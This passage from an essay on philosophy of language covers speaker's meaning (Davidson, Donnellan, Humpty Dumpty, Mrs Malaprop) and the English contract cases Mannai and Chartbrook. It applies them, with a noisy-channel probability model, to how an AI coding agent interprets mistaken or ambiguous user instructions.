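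Davidson liked Donnellan's reply and accepted his distinction between two uses of descriptions, but saw "almost no connection" between the reply and the distinction. MacKay had objected that nobody can change what words mean just by intending to. Davidson agreed, but added that speakers can change what their words mean if they believe the hearer has adequate clues to the new meaning. This defends Donnellan's use of "glory". The observer in court doesn't need that defence, because "Smith's murderer" keeps its normal meaning even when the observer uses it to talk about an innocent man. On this view, MacKay's objection never applied to Donnellan's original claim, so Donnellan didn't need to answer it, though his answer was good.

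Davidson was right that the two cases differ. Two students might use "the rock" as a nickname for a heavy textbook. When one asks the other to bring the rock, the word has a new meaning for them, as "glory" did for Donnellan. In the other kind of case, somebody might see a grey book in poor light, take it for a rock and ask a friend to bring "the rock". Here the word has its ordinary meaning, and the speaker would withdraw it on seeing that the object was a book.

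But the expectation constraint applies to both requests. In each, the speaker can intend the hearer to bring the book only if the speaker expects the hearer to identify it. So Donnellan could rightly use the constraint to explain why he couldn't refer to a book by asking the next person he saw to bring him "the rock". Davidson's separation is about what happens to the words, and it doesn't undermine that explanation.

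### The insults in *Top Hat*

Donnellan's argument assumes that people who mean something intend a hearer to understand it. Talmage quotes a counterexample from Dummett's 1986 reply to Davidson. In the film *Top Hat*, Eric Blore's character insults an Italian policeman at length in English and is dismayed to find that the policeman knows the language.

The insults clearly had a literal meaning before the policeman reacted, although the speaker did not intend him to interpret them. Davidson identified literal meaning with first meaning, which depends on how the speaker intends the hearer to interpret the words. On this account, the insults should have had no literal meaning. Dummett concluded that sentences have literal meanings because they belong to a conventional language, so a speaker need not form any special intention to make them meaningful.

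Woodfield reaches a similar conclusion with one of MacKay's phrases. If you mention the square root of 25 to somebody who knows nothing about square roots, you have still referred to five, even though the listener has failed to grasp it. This seems true even if you knew beforehand that the listener wouldn't understand. Devitt goes further and denies that meaning something requires any intention to communicate, since people think aloud, make notes, and sometimes enjoy being too clever for their listeners.

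Davidson returned to such cases in "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990). He wrote that when somebody says something insulting in a language he believes his hearers don't understand, the audience "for the purpose of interpretation is obviously just the speaker himself". On this view, the character in *Top Hat* would have the required intention after all, because he intends to interpret his own words as insults.

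Talmage argues that this answer lets Humpty Dumpty back in. Davidson had excluded him on the ground that he knew Alice could not interpret "glory" as he did. But Humpty Dumpty could interpret it that way himself, and knew that he could. Davidson therefore faces a dilemma:

- If speakers can be their own audience, Humpty Dumpty's words can mean what he says they mean.
- If they cannot, the insults in *Top Hat* have no first meaning, although they plainly have a literal one.

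Davidson might reply that Humpty Dumpty was talking to Alice and not to himself. But Blore's character was addressing the policeman, and Davidson didn't count the policeman as the audience because the speaker did not expect him to understand. Humpty Dumpty did not expect Alice to understand either. One obvious difference is that the insults were in ordinary English, which anyone who knew the language could have followed. But Davidson cannot rely on that without conceding Dummett's point about conventional meaning.

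Talmage's own solution drops the speaker's intention and returns to Davidson's earlier work on radical interpretation. On this proposal, an utterance literally means what an interpreter starting from scratch would take it to mean. An interpreter who studied Blore's character would find that he used English words much as other English speakers do, so the insults mean what they seem to mean. An interpreter who studied Mrs Malaprop would find that she regularly used "epitaph" in connection with epithets. The proposal explains both cases without reference to conventions or the wish to be understood.

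It is less clear what Davidson's account implies about Humpty Dumpty. An interpreter who knew only how he had used "glory" in the past might find no sign of his special meaning. But Davidson sometimes imagined an omniscient interpreter, who also knows how a speaker is disposed to use words in future. Humpty Dumpty cannot acquire a new disposition just by announcing it, but with some effort he could train himself to use "glory" wherever other people would say "a nice knockdown argument". Talmage thinks he probably hadn't done this, but if he had, his words meant what he said they meant.

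She accepts this result. She thinks a view of language becomes absurdly individualistic only if it allows words to have meanings that nobody else could discover even in principle. Other people could discover a trained disposition to use "glory" in a regular way. In basic cases, her view requires only that speakers be disposed to apply their words regularly to things and events that others can observe.

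Talmage's proposal deals with *Top Hat*, but it fits habitual usage better than a deliberate departure from it. Donnellan was presumably disposed to use "glory" as everyone else does, and his closing sentence went against that habit. Talmage could say that Donnellan was disposed to use the word differently at the end of a reply to MacKay, but a disposition that covers a single occasion is hard to distinguish from the intention it was supposed to replace. Goodman Ace's "We're all cremated equal" raises the same difficulty.

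### A sincere Humpty Dumpty

The expectation constraint depends on speakers' beliefs, which may be false. The Open University course notes that someone who wrongly believes they can make a large deposit can still go to the bank intending to make it. Similarly, a Humpty Dumpty who wrongly believed that everyone uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" could say "There's glory for you!" and expect Alice to understand. She would be as puzzled as she is in the book. But because he believes she will understand, he can intend her to, and Donnellan's argument gives no reason to deny that he means "a nice knock-down argument" by "glory".

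This sincere Humpty Dumpty is in much the same state of mind as Mrs Malaprop. Both are wrong about a word and confident that others use it as they do. People understand Mrs Malaprop because her words contain clues to what she means, whereas Alice finds none in "glory". Mrs Malaprop is unaware of those clues, so her beliefs cannot explain why she is understood and he is not.

The cases so far differ in what the speaker expects and in whether the hearer understands:

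| | The hearer understands | The hearer does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker expects the hearer to understand** | Mrs Malaprop's "epitaphs"; Donnellan's "glory" | The sincere Humpty Dumpty's "glory" |
| **The speaker expects the hearer not to understand** | The insults in *Top Hat* | Humpty Dumpty's "glory" in the book |

The constraint allows everything in the top row and excludes everything in the bottom row. It gives the expected answer for Mrs Malaprop, for Donnellan and for the original Humpty Dumpty. The insults are a counterexample if the constraint is supposed to cover all literal meaning. It also allows the sincere Humpty Dumpty, which is a doubtful case.

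Whether Humpty Dumpty is a problem for intentionalists depends on what kind of meaning is at issue. They can accept that he meant a knock-down argument and failed to get it across, much as someone can write a letter to a friend that never arrives. Failed communication is common, and a theory of speaker's meaning should leave room for it. According to Puolakka, William Irwin goes much further, holding that even the original Humpty Dumpty's utterance really did mean "there's a nice knockdown argument for you" if he had the intention he claimed.

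It is harder to accept that the sincere Humpty Dumpty's *words* meant this. If his belief that Alice could understand were enough, then on Davidson's account they did, even though nothing available to her pointed to that meaning. Davidson could avoid this result by requiring that the belief be justified. He wrote that speakers can change what their words mean provided they believe, "and perhaps are justified in believing", that the hearer has adequate clues. In the essay printed just before the one on malapropisms in *The Essential Davidson*, the requirement appears without the "perhaps". There, what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues he has given and on other evidence that he justifiably believes the hearer has. Davidson concluded that "the speaker can be wrong about what his own words mean".

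If the belief must be justified, a Humpty Dumpty who merely assumes that everyone shares his usage no longer qualifies. But suppose he had written to Alice the day before to explain what he means by "glory", and the letter was lost in the post. He would have a good reason to expect her to understand, but she would still have no clue to his meaning. He would therefore meet a condition on the speaker's reasons but fail one on what the hearer can work out. Puolakka's account of Davidson includes the second condition, called "the requirement of interpretability", which says that speakers must make it possible for the hearer to reach the intended interpretation.

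### "Clean up the folder"

In the fifth instruction, a user told the coding agent to "Clean up the folder", having privately decided that the phrase would mean deleting the invoices. *Top Hat* threatens Donnellan's argument less here than it did with insults. People can insult a policeman for their own satisfaction, but someone who instructs an agent wants it to act on the words. So it is reasonable to require that the user intend the agent to understand, and the result depends on what the user expects.

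If the user knows that the agent has no way to discover the private meaning, they cannot mean "delete the invoices". They may want the invoices gone, and may hope that the agent happens to delete them, but they have not asked for it. If they expect and intend the agent to tidy the folder in the usual way, that is what they meant, and an agent that sorts the files and keeps the invoices has not misunderstood the user.

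The user may instead be a sincere Humpty Dumpty. Perhaps they and a colleague always call deleting old invoices "cleaning up", and the user assumes the agent has seen the messages in which the two agreed on this. With that assumption, the user can intend the agent to delete the invoices, and does mean that. But if the agent has not seen the messages, it has only the four words and the folder to go on, just as it did with the user who expected nothing.

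The constraint explains why nobody can give an instruction just by privately deciding what their words mean. It also distinguishes between two users who look the same to the agent, so the agent cannot use it to find out which one it is dealing with.

Davidson's idea that speakers can be their own audience does apply to one version of the case. A user might write "clean up the folder" in a file of reminders, meaning that they should delete the invoices on Friday. The private meaning raises no difficulty, because the user can reasonably expect to understand their own note. An agent that later finds the file is reading a message the user meant only for themselves.

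### Saying in advance what a word will mean

The user could avoid all this by first writing, "When I say 'clean up' about this folder, I mean delete the invoices." Lewis Carroll defended the right to define words this way. In a passage from his *Symbolic Logic* that *humpty dumpty principle in definitions* (2012) quotes, he imagines an author who announces at the start of a book that "white" will always mean "black", and he responds, "I meekly accept his ruling, however injudicious I may think it."

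An announcement like this satisfies the expectation constraint, because the user now has good reason to expect the agent to understand, and the agent has the clue it needs. Conventionalists can also accept it as a small convention between the user and the agent. It doesn't show that Humpty Dumpty was right, because people generally have to announce a new usage beforehand and in words that already have a familiar meaning, as explained in the Open University course. The user's definition works only because the agent understands "delete" and "invoices" in their ordinary senses.

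The timing of the explanation also matters. Humpty Dumpty explained "glory" too late for Alice to understand his first use of it, but she would have understood if he had used it again straight afterwards. Instead he moved on to "impenetrability" and puzzled her again. Likewise, a user who says "I meant delete the invoices" after the agent has tidied the folder has given it a new instruction and a definition for next time, but the agent could not have followed that definition when it tidied the folder.

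Even a definition given in advance needs some interpretation. The 2012 post reads Carroll as requiring authors to stick to their definitions throughout. But if the user next writes "Clean up the error messages", they almost certainly want clearer messages, and the definition covered only the folder. The agent must also have access to the definition when the instruction arrives. If the user gave it in an earlier conversation that the agent can no longer see, the user is in the same position as the Humpty Dumpty whose letter was lost in the mail.

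## How recognizable an intention must be

Donnellan answered the Humpty Dumpty objection by claiming that speakers cannot intend a hearer to understand something if they believe the hearer has no chance of grasping it. Some philosophers require more of speakers, while others think even this requirement is too strong. Others judge by what a hearer could work out from the words and the context, rather than by what the speaker expects. The difference matters for instructions because a user can be wrongly confident that an agent will understand.

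### How much a speaker must expect

Devitt collects the versions of the expectation constraint that philosophers have proposed. Some are about intentions in general and some only about communication, but they run roughly from strong to weak:

- Grice wrote in 1971 that a person who intends to do something "is sure that he will in fact do" it.
- Stephen Schiffer (2005) held that a speaker cannot use "she" to refer to a particular woman without expecting the hearer to recognize which woman it is.
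- Reinaldo Elugardo and Robert Stainton (2004) held that speakers' intentions depend on their reasonable expectations about what the hearer can figure out. The speaker need not expect that the hearer will actually do it.
- Grice, discussing a wave of the hand, required only that the person waving be in a position to suppose that there is "at least some chance" of success.
- Elsewhere Grice excluded only results that a person knows have no likelihood of coming about. Stephen Neale's version is "I cannot intend what I believe to be impossible".

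Grice's demand for certainty is too strong. A user whom an agent has already misunderstood twice may rephrase the request without much confidence and still mean something by it. Requiring the speaker to believe there is some chance of success may also be too strong. Suppose a user photographs a whiteboard and tells an agent to do the tasks written in red, without wondering whether the agent can see colours. This user has no view about the agent's chances, so only the last two versions, which exclude only results the speaker considers hopeless, clearly allow the intention.

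Devitt rejects even those two. Donnellan had remarked in a footnote that people whose lives are at stake may try anything, and Devitt imagines a shipwrecked woman whose only hope is to swim to shore. She doesn't believe she will get there, or even that she can. But she has nothing to lose, so it is rational for her to intend to reach the shore. Even if she thinks it impossible, she knows her beliefs are sometimes wrong and can set out hoping that this one is.

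Speakers can be as desperate as the swimmer. A traveller in a burning hotel may shout in Icelandic that there is a child on the third floor, convinced that nobody nearby understands the language. She surely means that there is a child there. But she and the swimmer have no better option, whereas Humpty Dumpty could have said "a nice knock-down argument", and a user who wants the invoices deleted can type "delete the invoices". When people could use words that would work but choose words they believe are hopeless, it is hard to believe they are trying to be understood.

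In place of the constraint, Devitt suggests the psychological generalization that, other things being equal, the less people believe they will succeed in something, the less likely they are to intend it. He thinks this is enough to deal with Humpty Dumpty, who ought to realize that Alice is very unlikely to learn anything about an argument from "glory". But the generalization only makes Humpty Dumpty's intention unlikely, and the objection was that a speaker *could* mean anything by any word. Devitt can accept that possibility more easily than a follower of Grice can, because he thinks that what speakers mean depends on the thoughts they express and not on any wish to communicate them.

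### Speaking in order to be misunderstood

Some speakers choose words they want the hearer to misunderstand. David Lewis described a trickster who knows that Owen is on his way to the river. While people are discussing how short of money Owen is, the trickster remarks that Owen is off to "the bank". Michaelson develops similar cases in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, Sneaky Reference* and calls them sneaky reference.

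In one case, two colleagues at an investment bank have just received enormous bonuses. One asks what the other did with his, and the other points out of the window at some parked cars and says, "I bought that." He knows his colleague will think of the McLaren, but he bought the used Toyota Camry next to it. In another case, two people called Sam work in the same department, and the hearer likes one of them and finds the other annoying. The speaker says that Sam is having lunch at the cafeteria, meaning the annoying Sam. He hopes the hearer will go expecting the Sam they like, join the annoying one anyway and come to like her.

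Michaelson thinks both speakers say something true but misleading, and reports that people he has asked informally nearly always agree. If so, "that" refers to the Camry and "Sam" to the annoying Sam, although neither speaker intends the hearer to realize this. A theory that ties reference to what the speaker intends the hearer to identify gives the opposite result, so both tricks count as lies under it.

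A Gricean could insist that such remarks are lies, and that we excuse them only because the hearer could never prove it. Michaelson answers by changing only what the speaker thinks. Suppose the speaker does mean the likeable Sam, and knows that she isn't at the cafeteria. Everyone would now call the remark a lie, even though the hearer has the same evidence as before and the speaker could offer the same excuse.

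Another reply uses Neale's weak constraint: perhaps the speaker can intend his colleague to think of the Camry, since it is not strictly impossible that he will. Michaelson objects that a constraint this weak does little to prevent the Humpty Dumpty problem. The speaker also intends his colleague to think of the McLaren, so "that" would have two referents. A Gricean might then say that the speaker performs two speech acts, telling his colleague about the McLaren and himself about the Camry. But the speaker is talking only to his colleague, and is going on record with him in a way that he will misread.

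On Michaelson's own theory, the rules of a language permit a range of interpretations for each expression, and a speaker commits to one of them. A speaker who says "Sam" may commit to any person of that name, whether or not the hearer can tell which. He compares this to a board game in which the players hide their pieces under opaque cups. Each cup covers a definite number of pieces, even though only one player knows the number.

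This theory excludes Humpty Dumpty's use of "glory", because English does not permit the word to stand for an argument, and it also excludes Mrs Malaprop's misused words. Michaelson accepts that words used in a deviant way have no literal meaning, though the speaker may still communicate something with them. A defender of Davidson would find that unacceptable.

The tricks don't carry over easily to requests, because what a speaker means by a request is much harder to separate from what the speaker wants the hearer to do. Suppose a folder holds two reports and a user types "Delete the report", privately intending "the report" to refer to one of them but hoping the agent will delete the other. It would be strange to say that the user has asked the agent to delete the first report, since the user wants it to delete the second.

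### A standard outside the speaker

The evidence hearers have explains why they understand Mrs Malaprop but not a sincere Humpty Dumpty. A constraint on speakers' expectations cannot explain the difference, since both speakers expect to be understood.

In an essay on why speakers normally know what they mean, reprinted in *The Essential Davidson*, Davidson went part of the way by requiring speakers to be justified in believing that the hearer has the necessary clues. Speakers can therefore be wrong about their own words. He imagines two people with no common language who are left alone to learn to communicate. The best a speaker can do is to be interpretable, by applying a limited stock of sounds consistently to things he believes the hearer can also see. When he fails, we can say he doesn't know what his words mean. But he cannot be wrong most of the time. Nobody else uses this "language",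 so he cannot be misusing it, and if the hearer can interpret him at all, his words generally mean what he intends.

A justified belief is still a belief of the speaker's, and it can be false. King, in *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, goes further for words such as "she" and "that", whose reference changes from one occasion to the next. King imagines standing on a pier at a crowded ocean festival and fixing his attention on one distant competitor. He waves vaguely to the north, where thousands of people are in view, and says, "She looks like a strong swimmer." He finds it implausible that "she" refers to that woman just because he was looking at her and intended to talk about her. He hasn't done enough to let anyone know whom he means. On what he calls the coordination account, such a word refers to a thing only if

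1. the speaker intends it to refer to that thing; and
2. a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knows the common ground of the conversation would know that the speaker intends this.

The common ground is, roughly, what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted. King's second condition is a version of the recognizability requirement, the claim that an intention counts only if a reasonable hearer in that position could identify it from the words and the context. King idealizes the hearer so that a word doesn't lose its reference just because the actual hearer was daydreaming.

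The ideal hearer must also *know* what the speaker intends, not just guess correctly. Suppose a speaker points to a framed picture of Ernie and says, "He is smart." The back of the frame has a second picture of Ernie, which only the hearers can see, and they assume the speaker is pointing at that one. They think of the right person by luck, so King's second condition fails.

King applies the requirement only to what words refer to. He thinks speakers themselves refer to whatever they intend to talk about, regardless of their hearers. So on the pier King referred to the swimmer, although his word "she" did not. One can therefore hold that intention alone determines what speakers mean, but that it affects what their words mean only if a hearer can recognize it.

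### Which reasonable hearer?

*A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* rejects King's second condition. On its view, a speaker like the one on the pier communicates badly but still refers to the right woman. It also questions why the standard should be a reasonable hearer. If the aim is to describe what a speaker must do to communicate successfully, the standard should be the actual hearer, whose attention the speaker must first get if that hearer is not listening. But that standard cannot be right either, because if a word referred to something only when the actual hearer understood it, nobody could ever misunderstand what a word referred to.

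The paper then describes Julia, an absent-minded professor who holds that some objects made of natural materials are more than collections of atoms, but has no view about objects made of artificial materials. She waves towards a group of chairs, one wooden and the rest plastic, and says, "That is more than the sum of its atoms." Graduate students who know her views realize she means the wooden chair, but newcomers cannot tell. Julia has given no thought to who is in the room, so she is equally careless either way. The paper concludes that "that" refers to the wooden chair in front of both audiences. King could reply that the two audiences share different common ground with her, but then what "that" refers to would depend on which students had enrolled.

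Deciding how much the ideal hearer knows raises a similar problem. A hearer who knew everything on the speaker's mind could recognize any intention, including Humpty Dumpty's, while one who knew only what the actual hearer had noticed would hardly be ideal. Any choice between these extremes looks arbitrary without a justification. Michaelson doubts that an idealized hearer could recover every literal meaning, since sneaky speakers work hard to prevent it. He adds that describing what such a hearer would understand doesn't explain how real hearers come to understand anything.

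### Intended and public content

Witek, in *Intention and Responsibility in Demonstrative Reference*, proposes that an utterance can have two contents. The intended content depends on what the speaker has in mind. The public content depends on how competent hearers would interpret the words and gestures, and therefore on what they can hold the speaker responsible for.

Witek takes an example from the philosophers Kepa Korta and John Perry. A professor is lecturing in front of portraits of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the politician Dick Cheney. Without looking carefully, the professor points at Cheney's portrait and says, "That is a painting of the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century." Korta and Perry think that the professor referred to Carnap's portrait, and that any false beliefs among the students merely result from the bad pointing. Witek replies that the students are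 entitled to report that the professor called Cheney a great philosopher. Likewise, if a witness in court points at the wrong defendant and says, "I saw that man do it," the jurors are entitled to treat this as testimony against the man the witness pointed at.

Sometimes a conversation makes sense only if an utterance has both an intended and a public content. Suppose a speaker explains why Laurel fell by saying "He pushed him". The speaker means that Hardy pushed Laurel, but points at Laurel while saying "he" and at Hardy while saying "him". The hearer sees the mistake and answers, "That explains why Laurel fell. But it is *he* who pushed *him*", pointing the other way round. Only the intended content explains the fall, but the hearer's correction makes sense only if the utterance also has the public content that Laurel pushed Hardy.

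On King's account, the professor's "that" refers to nothing, because a reasonable hearer would identify a different portrait from the one he intends. Witek describes such errors more fully and extends his account to sentences that involve no pointing. When a user who wants to delete the 2025 report types "Delete report_2024.csv", the intended content concerns the 2025 file, but the public content concerns the 2024 file. Witek still has to say what the competent hearers know, so his account doesn't remove the problem of choosing them.

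### A conversation the assistant cannot remember

That choice matters more when a user and an assistant have different information. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI assistant on Monday that she is dropping the price list she introduced in May and going back to the one from March. For the rest of that conversation they call the May list "the old price list". On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and types, "Delete the old price list." The folder contains prices_march.csv and prices_may.csv. She believes the assistant remembers Monday's conversation, but the assistant has no access to it.

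She is sure that the assistant will understand, so she meets every version of the expectation constraint except possibly Elugardo and Stainton's, which requires her expectation to be reasonable. It was reasonable if she had switched on a memory feature that then failed without warning. It was less clearly reasonable if she just assumed that assistants remember everything, but she meant the May list in either case.

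A reader who had seen only Tuesday's message would take "old" to mean the March list and notice nothing wrong. A reader who had also seen Monday's conversation would know that she meant the May list. King's account does not specify which of these readers is relevant. It refers to the common ground and, as King notes, presupposes that the participants take much the same things for granted, but the shop owner and the assistant do not.

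The choice need not be arbitrary, however, if we first decide what we want to find out. To judge whether the assistant misread the message, we should imagine a reasonable reader with the information the assistant had. That reader would pick the March list, so the assistant did not misread the message if it picked that list too. To judge whether the owner was careless, we should imagine a reader with the information she had good reason to think the assistant had. If a memory feature was switched on, that reader would pick the May list, so the owner was not careless. A single ideal reader could not pick both lists, so we need a different reader for each question.

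### A notice with the wrong date

English judges have developed a standard of this kind for leases and contracts. The leading case is *Mannai Investment Company Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Company Ltd*, decided in 1997 by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Mannai rented offices and parking space in Jermyn Street, London, from Eagle Star on two ten-year leases that began on 13 January 1992. Each lease allowed Mannai to leave on the third anniversary of that date, 13 January 1995, if it gave at least six months' notice. Rents in the area had fallen, and Mannai decided to leave, but its notices gave the date as 12 January 1995. Eagle Star argued that the notices therefore had no effect.

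The judges found for the tenant by three to two. In their opinions, printed in Estates Gazette, they disagreed about much the same things as the philosophers. Lord Goff, dissenting, accepted that the tenant's wishes were obvious. But the lease specified what a notice had to do, and this one did something else: "The key does not fit the lock, and so the door will not open." Lord Jauncey, who also dissented, feared that nobody would know which errors a court could correct. Both relied on *Hankey v Clavering*, a 1942 case in which a landlord's notice said 21 December instead of 25 December. The court had held the notice invalid, however certain the recipient might be that the date was a slip.

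Lord Steyn, in the majority, agreed that "12 January" cannot mean 13 January, but thought the right question was how a reasonable recipient who knew the terms of the lease would have understood the notice. Such a recipient would have seen that the tenant wanted to leave on the anniversary and had got the date wrong by a day.

Lord Hoffmann reached the same result using the example of Mrs Malaprop. He wrote that nobody has difficulty understanding her when she speaks of an "allegory" on the banks of the Nile, partly because people know that an alligator is the kind of thing they might find there. Similarly, a man whose wife is called Jane can answer "Very well, thank you" when an acquaintance asks after "Mary", because he can tell that the acquaintance means his wife.

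Hoffmann said that "allegory" does not mean a large scaly creature, but that a person can use it to refer to one. He therefore sided with Davidson's critics against Davidson's conclusion that the words took on a new meaning. He also held that legal effect depends on what a reasonable recipient would have understood the speaker to mean, not on what the speaker actually intended, so an intention that nobody could detect has no effect.

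He traced the older decisions to a rule that let judges use background facts to correct a name or date only if the words matched nothing. To show how odd this was, he imagined a man who has bought tickets for himself and a friend to hear Beethoven at the Royal Festival Hall on 13 January, and tells the friend, "I'll see you at the Festival Hall concert on January 12." Under the old rule, a court would correct the date if the hall was empty on 12 January, but not if somebody was playing Stockhausen there that night. The friend would understand him either way. An agent follows the old rule if it corrects "utlis.py" because no such file exists, but never questions "report_2024.csv" because that file does exist.

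Hoffmann agreed with the dissenters that a notice must comply strictly with the lease. If the lease had required blue paper, a notice on pink paper would have failed, however clear its message. But this lease required only that the notice convey a certain message, and the notice did. The same distinction arises in programming, where a program that looks for config.json will not accept confg.json, though a colleague who reads "confg.json" in a message will know which file the writer means.

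The majority didn't need to find out what kind of error the tenant had made. One judge in the court below thought the tenant had misread the lease as allowing it to leave at the end of the third year, which would make the error a false belief rather than a typist's slip. Steyn refused to speculate, because a reasonable recipient would conclude in either case that the tenant meant 13 January.

The case was easier than the shop owner's in one respect because, as Hoffmann pointed out, landlord and tenant would both have the lease and could hardly disagree about the background. He accepted that some documents, such as those used in bankers' commercial credits, need a stricter approach because people with different knowledge could otherwise read them differently. An instruction that several agents will read in turn is more like those documents than like Mannai's notice.

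### A clear mistake and a clear correction

A compact version of the standard appears in the House of Lords' *Chartbrook Ltd and another v Persimmon Homes Ltd and another* (2009). Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, adopted a test from a judgment of 1981. A court may correct a mistake by interpretation if

1. it is clear that something has gone wrong with the language; and
2. it is clear what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean.

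He added that judges may use the background as well as the document to decide whether it contains a mistake, and that there is no limit to the amount of "red ink" a correction may need.

A notice can fail either condition. In *Carradine Properties v Aslam*, which Hoffmann and Steyn both approved in *Mannai*, a landlord gave notice in September 1974 to end a lease in September 1973. The date had already passed, so there was clearly a mistake, and the landlord must have meant 1975, when the lease allowed termination. The judge remarked that if somebody had typed 1976, the error would probably have been incurable. The tenant might have suspected a slip, but the landlord could have misunderstood the lease and meant 1976. A notice can also fail because the correction is unclear. In *Humber Oil Terminals Trustee v Associated British Ports* (2012), the court held that *Mannai* could not save a notice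 that might have referred to any number of dates.

*Chartbrook* itself concerned a formula. Persimmon, a house-builder, was developing Chartbrook's land in Wandsworth and owed it an additional payment of "23.4% of the price achieved for each residential unit in excess of" a guaranteed minimum, less certain costs. For a typical flat the minimum was £53,438. Suppose such a flat sold for £250,000, and leave the costs aside:

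| | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chartbrook's reading | 23.4% of (£250,000 − £53,438) | £45,996 |
| Persimmon's reading | (23.4% of £250,000) − £53,438 | £5,062 |

Over the whole development, the payment came to £4,484,862 on Chartbrook's reading and £897,051 on Persimmon's. Hoffmann accepted that ordinary grammar favoured Chartbrook. But £53,438 was a careful estimate of what the land under one flat was worth. It made sense as a minimum payment for the land, which Persimmon would top up if 23.4% of the price came to more, but not as a sum to subtract from the price of the entire flat. The House of Lords therefore found for Persimmon.

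The trial judge and two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal had seen no clear mistake in the same clause. Hoffmann admitted that an interpretation can seem tolerable to one reader and absurd to another, and that no statement of principle can prevent this. Jauncey was therefore reasonable to worry about where to draw the line. The test specifies what readers must be sure of, but competent readers can still disagree about whether it is met.

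Hoffmann's opinion also contains a slip. To show that a court may have to use different words from the parties, he gives the example of "12 January" instead of "13 January" in *Mannai*, which is the wrong way round. Anyone who knows the earlier case can correct this at once, but nothing in the sentence would alert other readers.

In the same decision, the House of Lords kept a long-standing rule that judges may not use what the parties said during negotiations to interpret their contract. It reasoned that such statements are usually irrelevant, and that arguing about them would make disputes more expensive and less predictable. The rule suits contracts better than instructions, because people sign a contract partly to replace everything they said before. A user who types another line to an agent is usually continuing the conversation, so the earlier messages are often the best evidence of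 what the line means.

### The test applied to the five instructions

With that adjustment, an agent could apply the *Chartbrook* test to the five instructions:

| Instruction | Is it clear that there is a mistake? | Is it clear what the correction is? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the bug in utlis.py" | Yes, because no file has that name | Yes, utils.py |
| "Delete report_2024.csv" | Not from the instruction alone | Only if other messages point to the 2025 report |
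| "Add authorization" | Not from the instruction alone | Yes, once the mistake is clear |
| "Delete load_legacy, the unused function" | Yes, once the agent finds code that calls the function | No |
| "Clean up the folder" | No | No |

The instruction to delete report_2024.csv resembles the notice that might have read 1976. Suppose the user had said earlier that the 2025 report was out of date and needed to be deleted. The agent would then have good reason to suspect a slip, but the user might want both reports gone. If the user had also said that the 2024 report must stay, both the mistake and its correction would be clear. Suspicion alone does not meet the test, and what the agent should do then depends partly on how much harm a wrong reading would do.

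"Add authorization" is a sensible request on its own, so the agent needs a further clue to tell that the user meant "authentication". If the user had written "Add authorization, so that people have to type a password before they can see the site", the mistake would be fairly clear and easy to correct, because passwords are for authentication.

The instruction about load_legacy fails in the opposite way. A search of the project shows that the function is in use, so the user is certainly wrong about something. On learning this, the user might keep the function, have the agent delete it and rewrite the code that calls it, or explain that they meant parse_old, which really is unused. Steyn could ignore the origin of Mannai's error because every explanation led to 13 January. Here the explanations lead to different actions, so the agent needs to know which is true.

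If a user tells an agent to "clean up the folder" and has privately decided that the words mean deleting the invoices, nobody else could detect a mistake in the instruction. A reasonable recipient would take it as a request to tidy the folder, and by the standard of the English cases, that is what the user told the agent to do.

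## Inferring the intended words from the mistaken ones

The test in *Chartbrook* requires it to be clear both that something has gone wrong and what the correction is. Clarity comes in degrees, and probability theory is one way to measure it. Engineers who build spelling correctors treat a misspelling as the right word distorted by a channel, like a bad telephone line, and try to work out the original word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace this use of the model to researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM around 1990. Psychologists have since used the same model to explain how people understand faulty sentences.

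### The noisy-channel formula

The model compares everything the writer might have intended by means of one formula:

P(intended | typed) ∝ P(intended) × P(typed | intended)

- P(intended) is the prior probability: how likely the writer was to intend this message, going by the context and general knowledge alone. It should not be confused with Davidson's prior theory.
- P(typed | intended) is the likelihood: how probable it is that a writer with this intention would type exactly these words, whether correctly or by a slip.
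- P(intended | typed) is the posterior probability: how likely it is that the writer intended this message, now that we have seen the words.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, we calculate the product on the right for every candidate and divide each one by the sum of all the products.

### A slip that produces a real name

Suppose a user typed "Delete report_2024.csv" but meant report_2025.csv. The numbers below are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the formula. Suppose the context favours the 2025 file by 0.95 to 0.05, perhaps because the user has just called it out of date, and that users type a file name correctly with probability 0.98 and mistype the 5 in this one as a 4 with probability 0.002.

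| Intended file | Prior | Likelihood of typing "report_2024.csv" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report_2024.csv | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0490 | 96.3% |
| report_2025.csv | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 3.7% |

The literal reading is still about 96% likely, even though the context favoured the other file by 19 to 1. Out of 1,000 such requests, 950 come from users who want the 2025 report deleted, and only about two of them mistype it as 2024. The other 50 come from users who want the 2024 report deleted, and 49 of them type the name correctly. So of the roughly 51 messages that name the 2024 report, 49 come from users who want it deleted.

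The result hardly depends on the 0.98 chance of typing the name correctly. The copy typists studied by Dhakal and colleagues left 1.17% of characters wrong, and if their errors were independent, they would get a fifteen-character name right only about 84% of the time. Using 0.84 instead still gives the literal reading a probability of about 96%. The probability of the particular slip matters much more. If the user's messages are full of typing errors, we might raise it to 0.02 and lower the chance of a correct name to 0.90, and the probability of the literal reading then falls to 70%.

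Stronger evidence about what the user wants can also reverse the result. With the original typing figures, the corrected reading becomes more probable only if the context favours the 2025 file by more than 490 to 1. Suppose the user has said that the 2024 report must stay. If the chance that they have changed their mind and now want it deleted is 1 in 1,000, the corrected reading has a probability of 67%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability rises to 95%.

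In ordinary prose, the context is often enough to identify the intended word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew", where "thew" is a real but rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people type a word correctly 95% of the time and mistype "the" as "thew" 7 times in a million. But after "two of", "the" is nearly five million times as common as "thew", so "the" is about 35 times as likely to be the intended word. Context rarely helps this much with file names, since "Delete report_2024.csv" and "Delete report_2025.csv" are equally good English.

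Jurafsky and Martin also report that a corrector that applies the formula to every word tends to replace rare words, such as names, with more common ones, so designers add safeguards. Google's system did not alter numbers at all, and careful systems make a correction only if it scores higher than the typed word by a set margin. A system that never altered numbers would protect everyone who meant the 2024 report, but it would also never catch this user's slip.

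### When no file has the name typed

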